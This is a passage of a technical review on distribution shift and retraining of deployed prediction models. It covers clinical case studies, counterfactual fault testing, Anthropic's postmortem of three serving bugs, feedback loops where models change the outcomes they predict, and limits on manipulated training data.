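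The tests detected changes in every part of the distribution. The median age was 44 in Colombia and 40 in the US. After weighting for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories still differed in frequency. The images also differed between the two countries for patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis. For older women with one common type of benign growth, for instance, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US and five in Colombia. Correcting for age or for the frequency of each condition would therefore have addressed only part of the shift.

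In the second case, the researchers tested a remedy. The model predicted which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source data covered 17,641 patients from general units at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2001 and 2012, and the target data covered 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. The tests found direct effects of the type of unit on patients' demographics, other illnesses and treatments. They found no significant direct effect on laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay, although this does not prove that these relations were stable. The likely common cause was the reason for admission, which was not available to the model.

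The model's largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both general and cardiac units, but it disadvantaged different groups. It was relatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in general units and relatively accurate for them in cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to equalize true-positive and false-positive rates across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units, where the gap in error rates between age groups also rose from 0.05 ± 0.008 to 0.16 ± 0.04.

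The paper's analysis had predicted that a correction made only in the source would not carry over to this target. Knowing the structure of the shift could therefore have prevented a harmful change, but it did not provide a correction that worked. One existing method keeps only the features that meet the conditions for fairness to transfer, but here it would have left no usable features. The paper recommends collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, and possibly retraining for each site, but does not test either remedy.

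### Choosing an update from a few labeled patients

Automatically selecting an adaptation method can partly replace diagnosing the shift. *AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for hospitals that have labels for only a few patients. The system chooses among adaptation methods, each combining a pretrained model, a set of parameters to update, a way of sampling the patients' data, and a choice of inputs. The inputs may be bedside signals such as heart tracings, health records, or both.

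The system scores each recipe by repeatedly training it on some of the labeled patients and predicting the rest. It also uses two pieces of information that need no outcomes: how closely the pretrained model's original task matches the new one, and how easily a classifier can tell source patients from target patients. Finally, it combines the best recipes with a simple default:

$$\hat f(x)=\rho\sum_r \tilde w_r\,\hat f_r(x)+(1-\rho)\,\hat f_{\text{default}}(x)$$

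Here f̂_r is the model produced by recipe r, and w̃_r is its weight. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how reliable the comparison is. If a recipe's advantage disappears when one patient with the outcome is left out, ρ falls and the default counts for more.

In the main test, researchers transferred models from Beth Israel Deaconess to another intensive-care unit. With 64 labeled patients per task, AutoAdapt had a mean AUROC of 0.701 on six tasks, compared with 0.656 for the best competing method. On all 20 tasks, it averaged 0.686, compared with 0.652 for an earlier reference method. The main results have no confidence intervals, and the researchers also used this dataset to develop AutoAdapt.

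A second test gave a much larger advantage, 0.877 compared with 0.585, with only one to six positive patients per task for adaptation. This result calls for caution because the researchers developed the system on the same dataset and evaluated it on few patients. Each run of the death prediction task included only six or seven deaths, so an AUROC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.1. The source and target data also come from the same Boston hospital and overlap in time, so some patients may appear in both.

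One comparison comes close to measuring how much information about the shift helps in choosing a model. When AutoAdapt chose among pretrained models by their results on the labeled patients alone, the mean AUROC was 0.562. Adding the similarity of the tasks and the distance between the source and target signals raised it to 0.646 and reduced harmful transfer by 67%. But the similarity and distance measures describe the size of a difference, not its cause, so they can't distinguish a new patient population from, for example, a faulty sensor.

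In both clinical studies, evidence about the cause changed the choice of remedy. At Michigan it led engineers to the data pipeline, and in the intensive-care case it was a reason against a fairness correction. Neither study compared a remedy chosen from a diagnosis with the best remedy chosen without one.

### Limits of replaying records

Replays usually rely on data that staff have already completed and corrected. At Michigan, a flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result, so a replay might give the model information that it would have lacked in live use. AUROC fell from 0.783 on stored data to 0.767 on live data. This difference could be due to chance, but an ordinary replay cannot detect a loss of this kind.

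Outcomes also arrive late. A full set of labels for 28-day survival takes four weeks, plus the time needed to record them. Subasri and colleagues allowed for such delays when they chose their 60-day window. A replay that retrains a model on outcomes not yet available at that point would make retraining look faster than it can be.

The largest omission in these studies is the model's effect on treatment. A warning may lead doctors to prevent the event it predicts, and the records then show a high-risk patient who stayed well. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues propose keeping the score from influencing some patients' treatment so that later updates can use their data to estimate untreated risk. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports on a simulation with 130,000 critical-care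 admissions, in which one mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining.

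## Simulations and incident reports where retraining is the wrong remedy

Retraining works when new records are a reliable guide to how inputs and outcomes will be related. They may not be if the data pipeline is broken, the model changes the outcomes it predicts, or somebody manipulates the inputs. A robust objective may not help either, because engineers build its ambiguity set around the same records. Most evidence on these problems comes from simulations and single incidents, which can show that a harm is possible and how it arises, but not how often it occurs.

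### Retraining on a data fault

In the music-streaming example, a failed database operation recorded zero activity for users who were still listening. Suppose that 60% of inactive users leave, compared with 5% of active ones, and that the failure records false zeros for three active users for every user who is actually inactive. The share of users with a recorded zero who leave falls from 60% to (60 + 3 × 5)/4, or about 19%.

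A model retrained on these records predicts 19% for everyone with a recorded zero. While the failure lasts, this is more accurate than the old prediction, so retraining seems to have worked. Once somebody repairs the database, only inactive users have zeros, and the retrained model underestimates their risk by about 41 percentage points.

Engineers therefore need to know how much a fault reduces the model's performance before they choose between repair and retraining, often before any outcomes arrive. Counterfactual model testing, a method by Leest and colleagues, estimates this reduction by reproducing current conditions on older records with known outcomes. It reproduces a pipeline change by introducing the same fault into the old records at the rate found in logs, which show, for example, how often the database operation failed. It reproduces a population change by reweighting the old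 records to match the current mix of users. It calculates the weights using only data that the fault did not affect, such as users' ages or the rows where the operation succeeded.

The model then makes predictions on the altered records, and the known outcomes show how well it does. Repeating the test without one fault gives the gain from repairing it:

$$\text{gain}_j=V(G_E,\;M_E\text{ with fault }j\text{ repaired})-V(G_E,\;M_E)$$

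Here V is the model's performance, G_E is the current population and M_E is the current state of the pipeline.

The mix of users matters even when the only decision is whether to make the repair. Suppose the model is right for 90% of students when their data are intact and 60% when their activity is falsely recorded as zero. For other users, the figures are 80% and 76%. The operation now fails for half of all users, and students have grown from 50% to 80% of the total. A repair would raise accuracy from 75.6% to 88%, a gain of 12.4 points. Testing the repair on the old population would show a gain of only 8.5 points.

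Leest and colleagues introduced simulated faults into the 12 public TableShift datasets and into records of music subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, in hundredths, for some of these tests:

| Data and fault | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Reproducing the population only | Reproducing the fault only | Reproducing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
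| TableShift, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| TableShift, changed codes or units | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Music, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Music, outdated activity figures | 11.4 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 8.5 |
| Loans, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimate, but an error of 0.07 or 0.08 on the music data is still large. On the loan data, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score, although reproducing both changes was best for accuracy and AUROC. Reproducing both changes also improved estimates of the gain from repair. For missing values in the music data, assuming no gain gave an error of 0.033, testing the repair on the old population gave 0.024, and also reproducing the population change gave 0.016.

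A 12-week example with the music service shows how engineers might use these estimates. The researchers introduced five faults, and outcomes became available only after 37 days. In week 6, the service failed to find many users' profiles, but repairing this would have gained little. In week 9, correcting the currency units was by far the most valuable repair. The full method identified it, but the version without population weights estimated that it would do slight harm. In week 12, restoring up-to-date activity figures would have lowered the F1 score.

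The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. This fall did not come from the introduced faults, and its cause is unknown. Like other methods that work without current labels, counterfactual testing can miss a change in why people leave.

These tests assumed that engineers had identified each fault correctly. When four faults occurred together and engineers had identified only some of them, the estimates were worse but still useful. The study did not test the effect of identifying the wrong fault, and it did not compare repair with retraining.

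### Tracing a shift to a component

DataFix can identify a suspicious column, but engineers still need to find the component that corrupted it. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose tracing that component with linked causal graphs. One graph covers the whole system, from input features to predictions to business decisions. Others show the inside of each subsystem, including settings such as the model version and the age of the data. Another covers the outside world.

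Suppose a company uses one model to predict which customers will leave and another to rank promotions to offer them. When the rankings suddenly change, engineers first apply an attribution method, such as the Shapley method of Budhathoki and colleagues, to the graph of the whole system. If predictions are stable but the company now contacts different customers, a new outreach policy is the likely cause. If the features describing customer activity have changed, engineers repeat the attribution on the graph of the data pipeline.

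If a setting such as the rate of parsing errors has a high score, engineers have found the fault and can stop searching. If the change is already in the first data to enter the pipeline, they turn to the graph of the outside world. A lasting change in behavior may call for retraining, but a service outage that has ended may require no action. If no known factor explains the change, the cause remains undetermined.

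Searching one small graph at a time keeps each attribution problem manageable and shows which team should investigate. The paper illustrates the idea with invented scenarios but does not test it. Weaknesses in whichever attribution method engineers use would also affect the maps.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

A model's output can get worse even if neither its inputs nor its parameters have changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a case from August and September 2025, when users complained about worse responses from Claude models. The company traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. This was not a distribution shift, but the early symptoms could have suggested one.

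From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 made the error more common, and it affected 16% of requests at the worst hour. A separate configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third bug, in the compiler that translates the model's code for its processors, could make the model skip the most probable next word. A workaround had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

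Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the faulty changes and replaced the approximate calculation that the compiler bug had affected. Retraining would have been useless because the new model would have run on the same faulty systems.

Diagnosis was slow because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates. Anthropic's regular tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

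Averages can hide such a fault. Suppose the routing error reduced the share of good responses from 90% to 60% for the affected requests. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall share would fall by only 0.24 percentage points. Engineers would need more than 60,000 graded responses to get a standard error half that size. Comparing servers would reveal the 30-point difference with far fewer graded responses.

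### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

Retraining data can also be misleading when every system works as intended. Suppose 30% of hospital patients with a certain warning pattern die under usual care. A model learns this risk and alerts doctors whenever a patient's predicted risk is above 20%. The doctors give extra treatment, which prevents half of these deaths. New records show a death rate of 15%, so a model retrained on them predicts a 15% risk for these patients and sends no alert.

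| Model in use | Predicted risk | Alert | Deaths among the 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| After one retraining | 15% | No | 300 |
| After two retrainings | 30% | Yes | 150 |

The records are accurate and P(Y|X) has changed, so a method such as DISDE would correctly report a concept shift. But doctors need to know a patient's risk without extra treatment, and that risk is still 30%. Recalibration, which worked well in many of the retrospective studies, would cause the same error as full retraining.

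Group DRO would not reliably avoid this error. If the groups are the periods before and after deployment and the loss is squared error, group DRO predicts whichever period's death rate is closer to 50%, because outcomes vary more in that period. In this example, it would keep the correct 30%. But if the alerts had reduced a death rate from 70% to 55%, it would predict 55% instead of the correct 70%.

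The same mechanism can make a sound model look as if it has degraded. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated doctors responding to alerts from a published hospital model. The model's measured AUROC fell as treatment became more frequent and effective, although its predictions had not changed. In further simulations, a 16-point rise in the treatment rate made the model's sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was.

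Their correction estimates how many outcomes the model prevented. If A is an alert and D is the bad outcome, the share of alerts that would have been right without the model's influence is

$$P(D^{\text{no model}}\mid A)=P(D\mid A)-\frac{\mathrm{CE}}{P(A)}$$

CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of the outcome. In the hospital example, 10% of patients trigger an alert, 15% of those patients die, and the alerts reduce deaths among all patients by 1.5 percentage points. The correction gives 0.15 + 0.015/0.10, or 30%. The correction requires an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works, but that estimate can be wrong if doctors choose whom to treat based on factors missing from the records.

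Predictions can also make themselves come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives artificial lung support. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients, and doctors withhold the treatment from anyone below 10%. These patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0% survival. Accuracy monitoring would not detect the problem, because the predictions have become more accurate.

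### How much harm the simulations found

The best-known simulation is the study of 130,000 critical-care admissions from the previous section. An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), gives more detail. The researchers divided intensive-care records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death, simulated its use in the next, then retrained it. For a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if doctors had saved them.

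When alerts saved only 5% of these patients, the model's AUROC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when alerts had no effect. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly rated as safe, was 0.27 instead of 0.44. Saving more patients made the results worse, but much less than proportionally. Average specificity over all the retrainings was 0.60 when alerts had no effect, 0.48 when they saved 5% of these patients and 0.41 when they saved 50%.

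This is a large loss from few changed records, and some of it may come from two other assumptions. The researchers always set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. They also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died of neglect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model's specificity is 0.44. The alerts then remove four or five predictable deaths from the records, while neglect adds about four unpredictable ones. The threshold must fall to catch 90% of the recorded deaths, which causes more false alarms. But Vaid and colleagues state that retraining also harms models when there is little or no neglect.

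One model can also spoil the training data for another. In the same study, a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury also helped them prevent some of the resulting deaths. A new model trained on those records to predict death had a specificity of 0.58 when doctors prevented 5% of the kidney injuries the first model correctly predicted, compared with 0.63 when the first model wasn't used. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the study's published version found a loss of 8% to 15% of specificity in this scenario. Before retraining a model, hospitals would therefore have to consider every model that had affected their records.

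An estimate of the harm based on a real system is lower. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied 100 consecutive alerts using staff surveys and patient charts, then used the results to choose realistic settings for a simulation. In the most realistic setting, alerts prevented about 10% of the bad outcomes. Each retraining changed the area under the curve by less than 2 percentage points, although the effect added up over time. The difference between this result and that of Vaid and colleagues shows how much the harm depends on the model and the simulation's assumptions.

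A model's wrong predictions can also change the outcomes it is later retrained on. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that wrongly predicts that a patient is dying. Doctors may then move the patient to palliative care, where the patient dies. If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died anyway and the model wrongly flags 20% of the others, the records could show up to 280 deaths. A model retrained on those records learns to repeat its own errors, and it appears accurate because the recorded outcomes match its predictions.

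Adam and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. Their results suggest several ways to limit the damage:

- Accept fewer false alarms. The threshold with the best initial F1 score wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A threshold that flagged 9% gave better performance on average over later years.
- Use a simpler model. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much more than logistic regression, because they could memorize the wrong labels. Regularization substantially reduced the harm.
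- Keep the old data. Frequent updates did more damage when each one discarded older records.

The last finding conflicts with the study of seven Toronto hospitals, where retraining on only the previous 60 days of data worked best. Discarding old records helps a model adapt to an outside change such as the pandemic, but also removes the only data the model has not influenced. The right training window therefore depends on the cause of the shift.

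Cleaning the new data is difficult. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, methods for detecting wrong labels did no better than chance on credit data. Leaving out every patient the model had flagged worked best, but it removes many of the patients who matter most. Vaid and colleagues tried excluding patients whose treatment had changed because of an alert, and separately tried recording that change as an extra input, but neither fully restored specificity. Both methods require hospitals to record which alerts staff acted on, which few other uses of the records need.

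Developers already face this problem when they replace a score in use. Scottish general practitioners could see one version of a national score for emergency admission risk while researchers developed the next. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors may have been acting on the old score. A replacement trained on the resulting records could rate some patients as low-risk because doctors had used the old score to help them avoid admission.

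### Whether repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models that influence their own data. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appears when that model is in use. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

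Each new model is the best one for the data the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

A simple case from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows when this process settles. A platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with high predictions. If s is the viewing time that the video's quality alone would earn and b is the extra time for each predicted minute, retraining gives

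$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+b\,f_t}{1+\lambda}$$

The number λ is the strength of a regularization penalty on large predictions. Suppose s is 10 minutes, λ is 0 and the first prediction is 0. If b is 0.5, the next predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes, and they settle at 20, which is then the true viewing time. If b is 1.5, the next predictions are 10, 25 and 47.5 minutes, and they grow without limit.

With b at 1.5, a penalty of λ = 1 makes the predictions settle at 20 minutes again. The true viewing time is then 40 minutes, so every prediction is half the true value. The platform can still rank its videos by quality, but a hospital that needed accurate risks could not use such a model without correcting it.

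Hardt also shows how to measure the model's influence. In the example with b = 0.5, the prediction rises by 10 minutes and then by 5, and the second rise divided by the first equals b. This works only if nothing else changes. If viewers' tastes also shift during that period, the ratio reflects both causes.

For more general models, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

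$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. The model must influence the data only weakly and gradually. If this condition fails, retraining may still settle, but it is not guaranteed to.

Alert thresholds violate the condition, because a tiny change in a prediction can decide whether someone receives help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating was just below a cut-off received support and became more likely to graduate. It also repeats an example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, much as the hospital model alternates between 30% and 15%.

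Their main result replaces the single stable model with a random mixture of models. If a training method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then choosing at random among all the models it has produced is approximately stable, however people respond to the predictions. Retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest, meets this condition for some common losses.

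A stable outcome can still be a bad one. If the hospital retrained on all its past records, the predicted risk would approach the 20% alert threshold and move slightly above and below it. Doctors would receive alerts about two thirds of the time, and 20% of the patients with the warning pattern would die, compared with 15% if the hospital kept the original model. The theory measures success by prediction error, so a model that predicts certain death has zero error if the patients then receive no treatment and all die.

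For this reason, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. They also suggest randomized trials in which some hospitals or wards use a model and others do not. Such trials are expensive, and the model may be outdated by the time they end.

### Inputs that someone manipulates

People may also change the data deliberately, as when loan applicants alter their records to look safer. Perdomo and colleagues treat such strategic behavior as a special case of their theory. If applicants respond weakly and gradually, repeated retraining can settle on a model that accounts for the manipulation.

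Manipulation can resemble a harmless covariate shift. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have a long account history and 5% of them default. Another 250 people then make their records look the same, and 40% of them default. The true default rate for this kind of record rises to (50 + 100)/1,250, or 12%. But before any loans go bad, the lender sees only that more applicants have a long history. Importance weighting would give more weight to the old long-history cases, which had a 5% default rate, so the model would still predict a 5% default rate for these applicants.

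The guarantee for repeated retraining also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way. Attackers can change their behavior after each update. A model that adapts to its inputs then lets them influence its later decisions, including those about other people.

The possible damage depends on how much of the new data an attacker controls and how far each record can move the model. Suppose a system updates its estimate of a feature's average, and an attacker controls 5% of the inputs. If the system limits every value to within four standard deviations of the old average, the attacker can move the new average by at most 0.2 standard deviations in one update. Without that limit, the attacker could move the average by any amount. Even with the limit, small changes can add up over many updates if each update starts from the previous average.

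Engineers can limit the risk from manipulated data by restricting the influence of each data source, capping the model's total change from a trusted earlier version, and keeping that version ready for use. They can also test every update on labeled cases that outsiders cannot alter. These precautions slow the model's response to real changes, so when a system faces both manipulation and real changes, engineers need evidence about who produced the new data before they retrain on it.
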